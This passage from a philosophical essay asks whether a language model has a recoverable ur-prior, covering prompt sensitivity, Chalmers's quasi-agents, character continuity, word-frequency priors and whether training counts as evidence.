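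Khan and colleagues found that models can be poor at imitating the people they are asked to play. They prompted models to answer survey questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. With a simple instruction, the average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. So an observer who recovers the prior of a model playing a Nigerian shouldn't assume it matches a typical Nigerian's. The model could still have a prior in that role, because its answers can be consistent with each other even if they are unlike a Nigerian's.

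### Which entity the prior belongs to

One person can have a credence of 0.2 in rain and another 0.8 on the same evidence without either being inconsistent. Perhaps the two conversations about Leeds also involve two different believers. This possibility is easiest to understand on interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that those attitudes make sense of. Interpretationists don't require any particular internal mechanism, so they can look for attitudes in anything whose behaviour forms the right pattern, which need not be the model.

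Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the parties we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him discuss states that play the part of beliefs in interpreting behaviour without first deciding whether they are real beliefs. He argues that a quasi-agent is a virtual entity bound to the memory of a particular conversation, or thread, rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware. According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers also considers a virtual instance of the model, which may be spread over several machines. Congdon objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. That may be so, but an observer who only wants a function that predicts a system's answers can leave the question open.

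If Chalmers is right, the two answers about rain come from different quasi-agents, and neither quasi-agent contradicts itself. On the functional account, each then has an ur-prior, but a nearly useless one, because a thread that has answered one question provides only one credence to fit. Opening a new conversation for each body of evidence would also mean comparing different agents, so the observer would have to assume that threads with identical openings have identical dispositions.

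Treating each thread as a separate quasi-agent doesn't remove the problem on the dispositional account. Suppose that, an hour into a conversation, an observer makes two copies of it and asks about rain with different wording in each. Before the copying, the single thread was already disposed to answer 0.2 to one wording and 0.8 to the other, so the inconsistency was present in one quasi-agent. The observer can say that the two answers never belonged to the same quasi-agent only if the question opens the conversation.

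Other interpretationists attribute minds to the characters that appear in conversations. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that some of these characters have many of the marks of a continuous mind. It rejects both the view that the user is merely pretending alone and the view that a model with a mind is simulating a character without one. It mainly disagrees with Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who locates a character's mind, if there is one, inside the model that simulates it. On Birch's assumption, a character can't be continuous if several models take turns producing its words. *Chuck, Wilson* holds that it can, because the character's psychological continuity is what matters.

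On this view, the observer should look for one prior across every model that simulates the character, and should ignore what those models do outside the role. The view also makes stability more important. If a character's credences changed whenever a user rephrased a question, an interpreter would find less of a pattern and have less reason to believe the character has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat dispositions to act, along with internal representations, as something to examine before attributing beliefs and desires to language models. Prompt sensitivity could therefore be evidence against beliefs as well as an obstacle to measuring them.

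### Concluding that there is no ur-prior

The remaining response is to accept that the model has no ur-prior. This follows if the wording carries no evidence about rain and both answers are credences of the same agent. Accepting it also avoids hiding a large effect in an average.

Without qualification, however, this claim groups very different systems together. A model that moves from 0.50 to 0.51 when someone rephrases a question has no exact ur-prior either, and the same is probably true of everyone. It is more useful to compare the effect of wording with the effect of evidence. In the Leeds example, the change of wording shifts the log-odds by 2.77 and the wet pavements shift them by 1.39, so rephrasing has twice the effect of the evidence. If rephrasing shifted the log-odds by only 0.04, as in a change from 0.50 to 0.51, a single prior would describe the model very well.

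Even a model with no ur-prior may weigh evidence consistently. Under both wordings, the wet pavements multiply the odds of rain by 4. The observer can therefore predict the model's credence after the news from its credence before it, even though the earlier credence depends on the wording. Two wordings might also agree before the evidence and diverge after it, so an observer has to compare them at both points.

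### Training as part of the evidence

So far E has stood for everything the model has to go on, apart from the wording. It is easy to say what the prompt contributes to E, but a trained model also has information from its training. If Ruth had read millions of books, we would count what she remembered of them as evidence. If we do the same for a model, its training is part of its evidence in every conversation, and varying the prompt can't take it away. Call this evidence T. The most an observer can recover from the model's answers is then

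up(A | T),

a function that someone has already conditioned on the training. Like any evidence that never changes, T leaves the function beneath it undetermined.

An empty prompt doesn't solve this problem, since an empty prompt contributes no evidence but leaves T in place. Nor does it leave the model in a neutral state. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied what models predict when the text before the next word is uninformative. In four families of models, they found that models then lean towards words in proportion to how common those words are in the training text. They write a model's probability for the next word as

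P(word | context) ∝ (frequency of the word)^λ × (effect of the context).

λ ranges from 0, where word frequencies have no effect, to 1, where they have their full effect. Liu and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "we can find the ..." after openings that ranged from "In the Louvre" to "In this world", and λ rose as the opening became vaguer. In passages from Wikipedia, λ fell as the model read more coherent text, stayed high if the researchers shuffled the words, and jumped back up if they switched to a different article.

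This may be one way wording affects answers without carrying evidence. Suppose "yes" is four times as common as "no" in the training text (an invented figure). With λ at 0.2, frequency alone adds 0.28 to the log-odds of "yes". With λ at 0.8, it adds 1.11. A vaguer question that raised λ from 0.2 to 0.8 could therefore more than double the odds of "yes" without containing any information about the rain. Liu and colleagues didn't test this with equivalent questions, and the effect may vary between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, λ became negative after enough context, which means the model favoured rarer words.

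They call the word frequencies a Bayesian prior and the effect of the context a likelihood. The equation alone doesn't justify these names, because one can split a model's output this way along any direction in its internal space. The better evidence is that λ responds to how informative the text is, and that changing λ affects the model's behaviour. Reducing λ improved a small Llama model's performance on mathematical word problems, while increasing it made performance worse. Even so, this is a prior over words, so it doesn't give the model's credence in a claim, such as that it rained in Leeds.

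It is also a product of training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the frequencies were absent at the start and appeared within a few hundred steps. The untrained network can't show us the ur-prior without T, even though it has no evidence about the world. Its connections have random strengths and it can't yet use language, so it gives no answers about rain to interpret and has no discernible way of weighing evidence.

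Meacham imagines a robot that starts with a proposition already in its memory, and whose memory banks someone later deletes. If the robot's ur-prior were its initial credences, its beliefs would have to stay the same after the deletion. That seems wrong, because it has lost the evidence for them. We can tell what it would think without that evidence because its makers stored the evidence separately from whatever determines how it reasons. A language model has no separate memory bank of this kind. Training adjusted the same numerical weights that now determine how it responds to a prompt, so erasing them all would destroy the dispositions that the observer wanted to study.

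The nearest substitute would be to train a second model on the same text with all mention of some fact removed, then compare the two models. This would show what difference the fact makes to models trained this way. But on the functional account the two models are separate agents, each with its own evidence and credences. An observer who treats the second model as the first without the fact has to assume that removing the text changed only the model's evidence, and not how its credences depend on evidence.

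Training may not be evidence at all. Meacham describes a popular account, from Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, on which a person's evidence is the strongest proposition she is certain of. The calculation that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never produces exactly 0 or 1. If those probabilities are its credences, the model is certain of nothing, and on this account neither its training nor its prompt provides any evidence. This account is too strict to be useful, since the observer could no longer describe the news about wet pavements as evidence either. Lewis's account counts memories as evidence, so whether training qualifies depends on whether a model's weights are a kind of memory.

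A more practical alternative is to treat training as the cause of the model's dispositions, not as part of its evidence. Upbringing and evolution similarly help to explain how Ruth judges evidence, though she would not cite them. On this view, the recovered function is the ur-prior itself, with no earlier prior behind it. The predictions about what the model will say stay the same, but what we can say about the support for its beliefs changes. If a trained model has a credence of 0.99 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, we can describe it as having learned this from strong evidence or as having started out nearly certain. Its answers to further prompts fit both descriptions, however the observer words the questions.
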